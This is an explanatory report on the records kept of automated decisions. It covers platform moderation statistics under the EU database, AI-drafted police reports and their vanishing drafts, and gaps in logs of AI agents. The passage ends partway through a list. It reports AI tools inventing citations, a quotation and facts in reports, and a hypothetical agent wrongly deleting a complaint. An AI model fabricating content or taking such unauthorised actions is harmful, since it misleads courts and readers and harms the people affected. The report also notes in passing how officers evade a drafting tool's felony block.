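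On 11 September 2024, the number of moderation decisions by LinkedIn rose sharply. Because LinkedIn's statements used a specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections, the researchers could see that it was removing comments containing election misinformation, most of them several weeks old. They couldn't explain most of the other spikes because the platforms had used vaguer labels. Across the eight platforms, an average of 41% of statements used a catch-all category for content outside the "scope of platform service", down from 43% in the database's first months. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

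For one day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements in which the moderation date came before the post's publication date. These were only about 0.1% of its statements for the day, but a basic automatic check would have caught the error.

### How 98.9% accuracy can mean almost nothing

The largest platforms must also report how well their automated systems perform. The common format requires three measures. *Accuracy* is the share of all items that the system classifies correctly. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags.

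For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892, a precision of 0.8635 and a recall of 0.0015. That recall means the system caught 0.15% of violations, despite its high accuracy.

If all three numbers describe the same items, they also reveal how many of those items broke the rules. Call that share *v*, and write *A*, *P* and *R* for accuracy, precision and recall. The system misses *v*(1 − *R*) of all items and wrongly flags *vR*(1/*P* − 1). Together these are all its errors, which must equal 1 − *A*. Therefore:

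*v* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1/*P* − 1)] = 0.0108 / 0.9987 ≈ 0.0108

About 1.1% of the items were violations. The results for a million items would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 16 | 10,798 |
| Follows the rules | 3 | 989,183 |

A program that flagged nothing at all would get the 10,814 violations wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy would also be 0.9892.

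It is hard to believe that YouTube's moderation catches only 0.15% of violations. Suppose the system had made all 29.95 million own-initiative decisions in YouTube's report. At the reported precision, about 26 million of them would be correct. A 0.15% catch rate would then imply about 17 billion violations in six months, among some 1.6 trillion items. YouTube reported 479 million monthly users in the EU, so they would have had to post an average of about 18 items a day each. Even if the system had made only a tenth of the decisions, the average would be nearly two a day, although many users only watch.

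The three numbers therefore probably come from different sets of items, or YouTube measured recall in some unusual way. YouTube also gave ranges for some automation data where the format asks for averages, which may have added to the confusion. YouTube presumably knows what the recall number means, but readers can't work it out from the published numbers alone.

Applying the formula to the other platforms shows that they can't all have run the same kind of test either.

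| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | Roughly 3–10%, given the rounding |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Over 100%, which is impossible |

TikTok probably tested its system on posts that had already been flagged as suspicious, since it is implausible that 96% of all TikTok posts break the rules. Recall measured on such posts leaves out every violation that was never flagged, so TikTok's recall of 0.938 can't be compared with Facebook's 0.52. Facebook's lower figure may reflect a worse system or a harder test.

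Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all come from the same set of items, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 0.89 or higher. The company reported its results by country instead of by language, and the overall figures may be averages that are inconsistent with one another.

### The case for the database

Much of this criticism is about something the database wasn't built to do. Nobody could write or read 21 million individual explanations a day. Fixed categories lose detail, but they let a researcher with an ordinary budget count a billion decisions.

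There is also a good reason to leave out the posts, since a public archive of removed content would republish threats, private photographs and home addresses. Brandes, who checked the database's format against ten questions about decision records, defends the format on similar grounds, arguing that it is meant to provide transparency at scale and must exclude personal data. The notice the user receives may also be more informative than the public entry.

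The strongest argument for the database is probably that outsiders could find fault with it. They found the missing YouTube statements because YouTube had to publish two records in comparable categories. An organisation whose email filter loses 30 million messages doesn't have to publish any such record.

The platforms' errors also look fixable. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define terms such as "partially automated", make more fields compulsory and check the reports automatically before publication. Tessa and colleagues suggest that regulators ask a platform to explain when its statements don't match the measures it says it took. Regulators would still need access to some of the platform's internal records, because automatic checks can reject an impossible date or a missing language but can't detect a plausible but false account of how a decision was made.

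### When an AI developer moderates its own users

Companies that run AI chatbots also flag content and ban users. The content is usually a private conversation, so no audience sees whether the company acts.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then took her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account before the ban (O'Leary (2026)). People at OpenAI then reviewed whether its user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary wrote that the company didn't contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

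OpenAI told CityNews that it set a high threshold for referrals because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). Both concerns are valid when the user turns out to be harmless.

Like a decision to leave a post up, the decision not to call the police would normally never become public. This one did because the user later became the suspect in a mass shooting. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated the case and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police. A decision record would show who made the final choice, what they had read and how they answered their colleagues.

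According to O'Leary, OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account today. Checking this claim would require the conversations and both versions of the criteria. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 and asked for the release of the chat logs, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but found this account only after the shooter's name became public.

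The company's regular publications would not have revealed any of this. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. The count of government requests excludes cases that OpenAI took to the authorities itself. The page does not give the number of flagged accounts, bans or referrals to the police over violence.

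OpenAI also files an EU transparency report, which does count moderation actions. It covers only users in the EU, so it would not include the Canadian account. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts warnings under the heading for suspensions, and that one item can lead to several actions. A reader can't tell from the totals alone how many users got a warning and how many lost access.

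Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes more about bans. According to its transparency page, it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). In the previous six months it had banned 1.45 million accounts. The page doesn't explain the nearly eightfold rise, which could reflect better detection, more users or a few operators creating accounts in bulk.

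The rate of mistaken bans also can't be determined from the appeals. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.4% of all bans. As with complaints about lost email, the true error rate could be much higher, because many wrongly banned users may have given up or opened another account. The page also omits the number of referrals to the police.

OpenAI published such a count on 30 October 2026, when it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no total for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or result. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't listed the numbers it will contain. The most useful addition would be the number of accounts that reviewers considered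 referring but didn't, such as the one in the Tumbler Ridge case, because a count of referrals leaves them out.

Some information is public about what OpenAI handed over in one case it cited as a success. Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer argues OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the court can't tell what he was responding to.

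## How a generated document loses the history of who wrote what

Unlike a chat log, a finished report doesn't keep the user's words separate from the model's. After someone edits a generated draft and files the result, the generated sentences look just like the typed ones, and only records from earlier in the process can show which are which. Police reports are the best-documented case, partly because defense lawyers have good reason to ask who wrote them.

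### From recording to filed report

In a hypothetical example, a police officer interviews a clothes shop assistant about a theft with a body camera running. Software transcribes the audio, and the officer dictates a few extra remarks. A language model receives the transcript, the remarks and a *prompt*, an instruction describing what kind of text to write, and produces a first draft. The officer edits and signs it, a supervisor approves it, and the department files the final version.

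| Stage | What a reviewer can't find out if nobody kept it |
|---|---|
| Recording and transcript | Whether the assistant said what the report attributes to her, and whether the software misheard |
| Prompt and officer's remarks | Whether a statement in the draft came from the officer, and what the prompt told the model to include or leave out |
| First draft | Which sentences the software wrote |
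| Edits | Who changed a sentence, and when |
| Approval | Who accepted responsibility, and for which version |
| Filed version | What the prosecutor and the court read |

A reviewer who has only the recording and the filed version can find an error but not its origin. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test in which the tool Draft One processed the audio from a past case in Australia. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage the woman said there had been no threats. An officer caught the mistake because the point of the test was to check the draft.

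If an officer had filed that report in a live case and the draft had disappeared, the footage would still have shown that the statement was false. But nobody could have proved whether the software introduced it and the officer carelessly missed it, or the officer made it up, which could end a career.

Models can introduce such errors even when the transcript is accurate, because they draw inferences from it. *SB 524* (2025), a California bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, relays a healthcare worker's testimony that a medical note-taking tool described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

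### The drafts that vanished

Axon, the maker of Draft One, also sells body cameras and Tasers. Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT and works only from a camera's audio. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, Axon says that 600 US police departments use the tool and that it has contributed to 600,000 reports.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One that drew on Axon's manuals and on public records from police departments. Many departments keep their reports in another company's records system. Their officers edited the draft in a browser window and pasted the text into that system. The draft disappeared when they closed the window, so a court couldn't order a prosecutor to hand it over. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that drafts disappeared "by design", because the company didn't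 want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

Another Axon employee compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a typed report. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors. That seems like a good reason to save the first draft, which is the only text the software wrote alone. It is a weaker reason to save every later edit, because by then the officer is usually the only one writing.

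Some departments couldn't tell which reports the software had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. A captain there had given Politico the same answer about six months earlier, according to EFF's guide to requesting these records. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 such reports from December 2024 to March 2025, because it required a disclaimer naming Draft One at the bottom of each one and a clerk could search for it.

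Officers can delete Draft One's automatic header or footer before filing a report, so a keyword search finds only the reports that still contain the keyword. Axon, the supplier, tracked internally which reports used the tool. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a request from Politico, an Axon representative first explained that no filter existed for such reports, then exported the data for them. Frederick's records officer had to depend on Axon to find out which of the department's reports had used the tool.

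*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025) includes Axon's full reply. The company said that an unalterable audit trail had recorded each use of Draft One from the first day, and that departments could retrieve it for any report. It had also recently added a way to export how many drafts each officer generated and submitted. Axon said the tool's handling of drafts mirrored existing police practice, in which only the final, approved report is saved and open to disclosure.

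The first part of the reply answers a narrower question than EFF asked. The audit trail could show that an officer had requested a draft and signed a statement about it, but not which words the software wrote. The second part describes a practice that made sense when officers wrote every sentence themselves and could later explain what they had written.

### What California and Utah require

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, applies when an officer uses AI to produce all or part of an official report:

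- The report must name each AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies at least who used the AI and any footage that went into the report.

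An early version of the California bill would have required police departments to keep every draft, according to the Legislature's digest. The enacted version requires them to keep only the first, which is the most useful. A reviewer can therefore see that a sentence changed between the first draft and the filed report, but not whether the officer changed it immediately or only after a supervisor objected.

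The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, which protects an officer who corrects a mistake from having it quoted back as earlier testimony. A defence lawyer can still learn a lot from what the officer cut from the draft.

The law's definition of AI covers tools that write narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report. It may not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot. The law doesn't apply to federal agents, since it covers only state and local agencies. According to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, litigation over immigration enforcement in Chicago revealed that at least one federal agent had used ChatGPT to help prepare a use-of-force report. The judge, Sara Ellis, questioned the agents' credibility and found discrepancies between official accounts and video.

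The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, is older than California's rule and requires less, though it covers other law enforcement records as well as police reports. It requires a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have read the report and reviewed it for accuracy. It doesn't require anyone to keep a draft or an audit trail, so readers learn that a report contains generated text but can't find out which text.

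In 2026 the sponsor of Utah's law proposed an addition. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made departments publish which of a tool's safeguard settings they required, which they didn't use, and which an employee could turn off. The Senate passed it 28 to 0, but the House killed the bill in March by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The proposal was sensible because a few settings in Draft One determine how much of a report's history survives.

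### A setting that is off by default

When California's governor signed SB 524, EFF pointed out that departments using Draft One could get Axon to change it, save the drafts some other way, or drop the product. Axon changed it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, describes a setting that keeps the original drafts. (The passage still announces the feature as a coming release for December 2025.)

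The setting that stores drafts is off until an administrator turns it on. Axon says this is because departments should update their policies before the software starts storing drafts. That is reasonable in a state that doesn't require departments to keep drafts, but California does. A California department that leaves the setting off loses a draft it must keep every time an officer uses the tool, and turning the setting on later presumably won't recover those drafts.

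| Item | Does the system keep it? |
|---|---|
| First draft, before any editing | Only with the setting on |
| Edited versions before the final report | No |
| Remarks the officer dictated or typed for the draft | No, only whether there were any |
| Officer's name, footage used, incident details entered | Yes |
| Text of the statement the officer signed | Yes |
| Changes to Draft One's settings | Yes |

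Unless a department changes the defaults, Draft One blocks requests to write about felonies or incidents that ended in an arrest. An officer can get around this by entering a lesser charge, but the log of incident details in the audit trail will show the blocked request followed by the altered one.

A second setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the footage it was based on. If the department keeps reports longer than footage, this setting breaks California's rule, and Axon warns departments with such policies not to use it. If a department seals part of a report by blacking out one passage of the narrative in Axon's records system, the system also deletes the entire original draft unless someone downloads it first.

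The signature log can also mislead. An officer can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks for a signature. If the officer stops there, the audit trail will contain a request for a draft but no signature. A reviewer might reasonably conclude that the officer abandoned the draft, when half of it could be in the filed report.

It also isn't entirely clear which text counts as the original. Before accepting a draft, the officer can make it shorter or longer, or add details and let the software rewrite it. Axon describes the stored draft as the initial version, which the officer reviews before inserting it into the report. After a couple of rewrites, the inserted version may differ considerably from the initial one, and anyone who compares the final report with the initial version would attribute the software's changes to the officer.

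There is little public evidence yet on whether California departments comply. In October 2025 the Fresno police told KVPR that Draft One already produced the necessary audit trail (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, 2025). They were still working with their supplier on preservation. The San Diego Police Department (2025) cited the new law when it barred its staff from using unapproved AI programs. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the department was asking suppliers about report-writing tools, in a request that stressed officers' control over content and structure. Los Angeles has a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a drafting tool.

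None of this shows that any department has kept a draft. An easy way to check is to ask a department how many reports with the AI disclosure it filed in a given month, and how many of their original drafts it holds.

Stored drafts would also let a department measure how well the tool works. Phoenix is testing Draft One from October to December 2026. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) lists the trial's measures as overtime, response times, arrests, time spent writing and similar quantities. None is a count of the errors that officers correct, which the department could estimate by comparing drafts with filed reports.

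### Comparing a draft with the filed report

Return to the invented theft. On the recording, the shop assistant says that the man took two jackets, pushed past her and said sorry on his way out. The department has kept the first draft:

*The assistant stated that the man took two jackets, pushed past her and apologised. The man appeared intoxicated.*

The filed report is slightly different:

*The assistant stated that the man took two jackets and forcefully pushed past her. The man appeared intoxicated.*

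| Phrase | In the recording | In the first draft | In the filed report | Where it came from, or who removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "took two jackets" | Yes | Yes | Yes | The assistant |
| "apologised" | Yes | Yes | No | Someone removed it after the draft |
| "forcefully" | No | No | Yes | Someone added it after the draft |
| "appeared intoxicated" | No | Yes | Yes | The officer's remarks, or the software |

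The word "forcefully" matters because force can turn a theft into a robbery. Without the first draft, a reviewer would find two claims in the report that aren't in the recording, "forcefully" and "appeared intoxicated", and couldn't tell whether the software or a person wrote each one. The draft shows that the software didn't write "forcefully". The officer almost certainly did, unless a supervisor also edited the text. It also shows that the software included the apology and a person removed it. Police1 notes that such a difference could be especially important if the missing information helps the defendant.

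The source of "appeared intoxicated" is harder to trace. The officer may have smelled alcohol and dictated the remark before the software wrote the draft, or the software may have inferred it from a rambling conversation. If the audit trail shows that the officer neither dictated nor typed anything, the first explanation is much less likely. It is still possible, because in Axon's own records system the software also reads what the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report. If the audit trail shows that the officer did add remarks, both explanations remain possible, and the only evidence left is the memory of the officer, who has already signed the report.

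California's law doesn't help establish who wrote what, because it defines a first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Axon also marks stored drafts as AI-generated. But such a draft may contain an observation that the officer dictated a minute earlier, and someone who trusts the label would attribute that observation to the software.

Storing the remarks would solve most of this and take little extra work, since dictated words already appear as text on the officer's screen. The remarks can supply an official report with facts that help decide whether someone goes to jail, which seems to outweigh the likely objection that officers would speak less freely. Axon tells officers to treat their remarks as "an informal memo for your eyes only", and those who expect a defence lawyer to read the memo may dictate less, leaving more gaps for the software to fill with guesses.

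According to Axon, a Draft One feature already compares drafts with the corresponding final reports to learn rules for each department's style. These rules capture recurring edits to style and formatting, not what a particular officer changed in a particular case.

### A disclosure without the history

Two Arizona cases from November 2026 show what can happen when a court learns that AI helped to write a report but learns little else about how it was written. A state trooper had arrested Anthony Quidera for drink-driving on 29 October, after reportedly seeing his car going over 100 miles per hour. The trooper's statement ended with a notice that Truleo, a rival of Draft One, had helped to generate it and that all the facts came from the officer's account.

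Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court ordered Quidera's release. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* reports that Fenzel noted in the order that the officer's original account was not included. He therefore could not assess whether the officer or the AI had written the allegations, and could not find probable cause. The prosecution continued, and the court scheduled Quidera's arraignment for 12 November.

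A lawyer for the trooper's department told Pereira and Watts (*AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*) that the trooper remains the author and must check each draft against the footage and other evidence. That policy settles who is responsible for the report, but Fenzel wanted to know what the trooper had said before the software rewrote it. Even California's rule might not have preserved that original account, because it requires departments to keep only the first draft.

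The second case involved Draft One. Police in Gilbert arrested a woman on 12 November after relatives said she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face. Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge because the narrative described no specific threats. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed to the narrative, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.

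Gilbert's police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county making such findings, so these orders may reflect only one judicial officer's view. Draft One blocks felonies and arrests by default, so for this arrest, presumably either the department had changed that setting or the officer had entered something else. Investigators could use the audit trail to check which happened.

The county's prosecutors have drafted a longer disclosure for officers to use. In it, the officer declares that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer supplied all the facts. This could be true of a tool that tidies up typed notes, but it would usually be false of Draft One, which takes facts from a recording and writes the whole narrative. Either way, the disclosure is another statement by the officer, and a court that doubts it will still want the notes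 and the draft.

Some prosecutors refuse AI-written police reports. The office in King County, Washington, has done so since September 2024, and Connecticut's prosecutors imposed a moratorium in 2026, according to Police1. A refusal works only if officers admit to using the tool or prosecutors can find out another way. Nobody could easily check in a department like Lafayette's, which couldn't list its own AI-written reports.

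### Letters that nobody reviewed

An officer signs a police report, but Australia's Robodebt scheme sent letters about welfare debts without anyone reviewing the individual case. From 2016, a government system compared people's annual income in tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks while claiming benefits. When the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

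Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other 13. She correctly reported no income while claiming. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would calculate that she had failed to report A$1,000 for every fortnight of her claim.

The wording of such a letter is easy to trace, because someone wrote the template and the software filled in the blanks, but the history that matters is the number's. A letter demanding A$5,000 looks the same whether the figure comes from payslips or from an average, and neither the recipient nor the template's author can explain the mistake without knowing about the averaging. To check the debt, a reviewer needs the annual figure, the fortnightly reports and the calculation.

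The government conceded in court in 2019 that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. By then the system had sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people. A caseworker who compared one woman's payslips with her average income would probably have noticed the problem, but the scheme had removed that step to save money.

### When errors reveal the author

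Readers sometimes discover that AI helped write a document only because it contains mistakes a person probably wouldn't have made. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the automated system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in a Robodebt case.

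Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed that it had used a language model, GPT-4o. It also agreed to refund part of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed, which may well be right. But readers of the first version had no reason to ask which passages needed extra checking, and they would need the drafts to identify those passages even after learning which model was used.

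Invented references are unusually easy to catch because anyone can look up a book and find that it doesn't exist. If the model had instead misread a real source or left out an inconvenient finding, Rudge would have had to reread the sources to notice, and even then the mistake would have looked like a consultant's ordinary error. As models get better at citing real works, fewer reports will be caught through invented references.

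## Why ordinary software logs do not show what an AI system did for the organisation

In an earlier invented example, an agent deleted a supplier's complaint from an office manager's mailbox. The operator probably has plenty of logs from that afternoon. They might show that the agent called a language model four times, that each call took about two seconds, that none failed, and that the job cost three cents. This would be useful to an engineer, but it doesn't help a reviewer find out why the agent deleted the complaint.

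### What engineers keep

Engineering logs mainly show whether software is fast, working and affordable. Engineers usually look at many requests together, so they don't need records of most individual ones. Many systems therefore keep detailed records of only some requests, a practice called *sampling*.

Suppose an agent handles 2,000 emails a day and the operator keeps a *trace*, the linked record of all the steps in one request, for one email in 100. The operator then has about 600 traces a month, enough to estimate the average response time. But if the agent wrongly deletes five emails that month, the chance that the operator has a trace of at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

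Some systems improve on this by keeping every request that failed or ran slowly. But a wrongful deletion usually runs at normal speed and is logged as a success, because the mail server deleted the message as the agent told it to. Engineers also rarely need last quarter's traces, so the operator has little reason to pay for storing them until a supplier raises a legal dispute.

The traces that survive often lack the text. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for naming and transmitting this kind of data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields that software should record for each call to a model, and marks some as opt-in, meaning that software leaves them out unless someone asks for them. For the deleted complaint, the fields would work out like this:

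| What the reviewer wants to know | What the conventions provide |
|---|---|
| Which model replied | The name of the model requested and, ideally, of the one that answered |
| How much text went in and out | Counts of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process |
| Whether the call failed | The type of error, if there was one |
| What the complaint said | Opt-in |
| What the manager had told the agent to do | Opt-in |
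| What the model answered | Opt-in |
| Who the agent was working for, and who approved the deletion | No field in the list for model calls |

By default, then, the reviewer might learn that the model read 900 tokens and wrote 40. OpenTelemetry leaves the text out with good reason, because it probably contains personal information. A log full of customers' emails is also worth stealing. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's warning that agents' logs can become a target for attackers.

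Turning on text recording doesn't guarantee a full copy, because the conventions let software shorten long messages. The conventions are also still in development, and the software vendor TrueFoundry notes that support for recording text varies by programming language. Several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a log may name OpenAI as the provider when another company's model answered.

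Individual products have their own defaults. Anthropic's Cowork is an agent that carries out tasks using a person's files and applications. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, it exports nothing until an administrator enters a destination. Current versions then export only *metadata*, meaning facts about a message without its text, unless the administrator changes another setting. (Some older versions export the text unless someone turns that off.)

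Cowork's metadata covers one of the gaps in the table by recording whether the user approved each action, rejected it, or had already given the agent permission. But no setting adds the text to this export for scheduled tasks that run in Anthropic's cloud, which are probably the tasks people watch least.

### Accounts that belong to nobody

The mail server also logs which account deleted the complaint. This may be a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If twelve employees use the same mail assistant through one service account, the log doesn't show whose instruction led to the deletion. If an archiving script uses that account too, the log doesn't show whether the assistant or the script deleted the complaint.

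Such accounts are very common. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the number of machine identities in businesses, including service accounts, access tokens and agents, at more than 80 for every human one. Sharing an account is convenient because it has to be set up only once and keeps working when an employee leaves.

Harmonic Security's vendor guide, *Securing Claude Cowork*, describes a feature that lets Claude work in an organisation's chat channels through service accounts. What Claude can reach depends on the channel, not on the person asking, and no single log lists all its actions. The best records are the logs of the connected services, which record actions under the service account. To find out who asked for something, a reviewer would probably have to match the times in those logs to messages in the channel.

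Letting the agent use the manager's own account would be worse, because the log would then show that the manager deleted the complaint. Bengio and colleagues describe growing support for "on-behalf-of" access, in which an agent identifies itself and proves both who authorised it and what it may do. The log entry could then name both the mail assistant and the office manager. This seems achievable, as the audit records for Microsoft's Copilot assistant already have separate fields for the user and the agent.

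### One deletion, four logs

The record of what a mail assistant did may be split among four companies: the operator that uses it, the software vendor that sold it, the model provider that the vendor pays for each call, and the company that hosts the mailbox.

| Company | What it may be able to show | What it probably can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Who set up the assistant, and what for | What happened inside the other companies' systems |
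| Software vendor | The instruction and the agent's steps | The text of the complaint, if the vendor never turned on recording |
| Model provider | The prompt and the model's answer, for a limited time | Which employee the call was for, and what the agent did next |
| Mail host | When the message disappeared, and which account deleted it | Why |

Someone has to combine the records held by the operator, the vendor and the model provider. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the identifier the provider gives each answer, which would let the vendor match its own entry to the provider's. Without it, the vendor would have to compare times, which is hard if it made hundreds of calls that minute. The operator may also have no contract with the model provider, in which case it has to request the provider's records through the vendor.

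More than four companies can be involved. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data under its own retention rules, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. If the agent sends the complaint to an outside translation tool, the tool's owner has its own rules.

The pieces of the record also expire at different times. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. The log of what happened to the complaint can therefore outlast the prompt and answer, as with quarantined mail, unless the vendor or operator keeps a copy.

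### When the provider keeps nothing

Some operators don't want the provider to keep a copy even for 30 days. A hospital or law firm may worry that hackers or a court could obtain its patients' or clients' details. Providers offer such customers *zero data retention*. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as not storing customer data after the answer is returned, except to comply with the law or combat misuse.

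Under a zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and its *Zero data retention* says it may keep the text of a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's stored conversations aren't eligible for the arrangement.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero retention, unless it has told them they are exempt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models.

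The providers keep this material to detect misuse, so it is a poor substitute for the operator's own records. A classifier built to detect cyberattacks, for example, is unlikely to flag an agent that discards a supplier's complaint.

An operator with a zero-retention contract can still keep its own copy of the text, and it needs to. The operator may leave the text out of its logs so that engineers can't read customers' emails. If the provider also deletes its copy to protect those customers, the prompt that led the agent to delete the complaint is gone within seconds of the deletion.

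### What vendors' audit logs leave out

Vendors of AI products for businesses also offer audit logs designed for reviewers instead of engineers. The coverage of these logs has improved quickly but still depends on the product, the subscription and sometimes how the employee signed in.

The clearest gap was in Cowork. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets customers download records of how their staff use Claude. The conversation history stayed on employees' computers, where administrators couldn't export it. Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. But Cowork was on by default, so an administrator who hadn't read the page could easily have ended up with months of work missing from the audit logs.

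Anthropic has since closed most of this gap. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that Enterprise plan customers could retrieve prompts, answers and tool activity, together with a verified user identity. The feature launched in beta and excluded, among other things, sessions run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms. The announcement doesn't mention the Team plan, which also includes Cowork.

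Recording starts only when someone turns it on. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, warns that if employees start using the system before then, nobody can fill the gap later. It also sensibly advises naming someone to review the records, because "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control".

The gaps in OpenAI's logs depend mostly on how people access its models. In December 2025 OpenAI added administrator actions, logins and the use of Codex, its coding agent, to the compliance logs for business customers. The logs now also cover runs of agents that customers build inside ChatGPT, according to the software company Elastic. But they leave out Codex sessions where the developer signed in with an API key, a password-like code for programs.

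The compliance logs also leave out applications that a customer's own developers build on OpenAI's models, as the security vendor Enkrypt AI points out. A company that built its own mail assistant would have to create its own logs. OpenAI keeps the compliance logs for only 30 days, so customers who want to keep them longer need to download them continuously.

Microsoft's audit log records who used Copilot, when, through which agent and model, and which files Copilot opened to produce its answer. The list of files could show, for example, that a summary of a contract dispute never drew on the contract. But the log identifies messages by number without including their text, so a reviewer has to open another Microsoft tool to read them.

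This separation appears to be deliberate, and it lets an organisation show an auditor the pattern of use without revealing every conversation. But Microsoft also lets administrators set the retention period for the conversations to zero days. The audit log would then show that an employee asked Copilot something at 10:14, but a reviewer would have no way to find out what. Some channels for talking to agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, don't appear in the log at all. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft writes audit logs only if the customer turns on a service that charges by the record.

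### Agents that outlast their authors

All these logs depend on the operator knowing which agents it has. Suppose an accounts clerk at a wholesaler sets up an agent in January, while the company is changing banks. The agent answers every supplier who asks about a late invoice with a promise to pay within 14 days. The company finishes changing banks in February, and the clerk leaves in March. In July the agent is still making the same promise, including on invoices the company disputes.

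Suppose an organisation set up an agent to reassure suppliers during a change of banks, and the only person who knew that purpose has left. The logs could still show the agent running on time, making successful calls and sending replies that follow its instruction. They would not show why it was set up. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an agent stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it.

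They propose an *agent register* in which each agent has four entries. For the clerk's agent, these might be:

- **Owner:** the head of accounts, by name.
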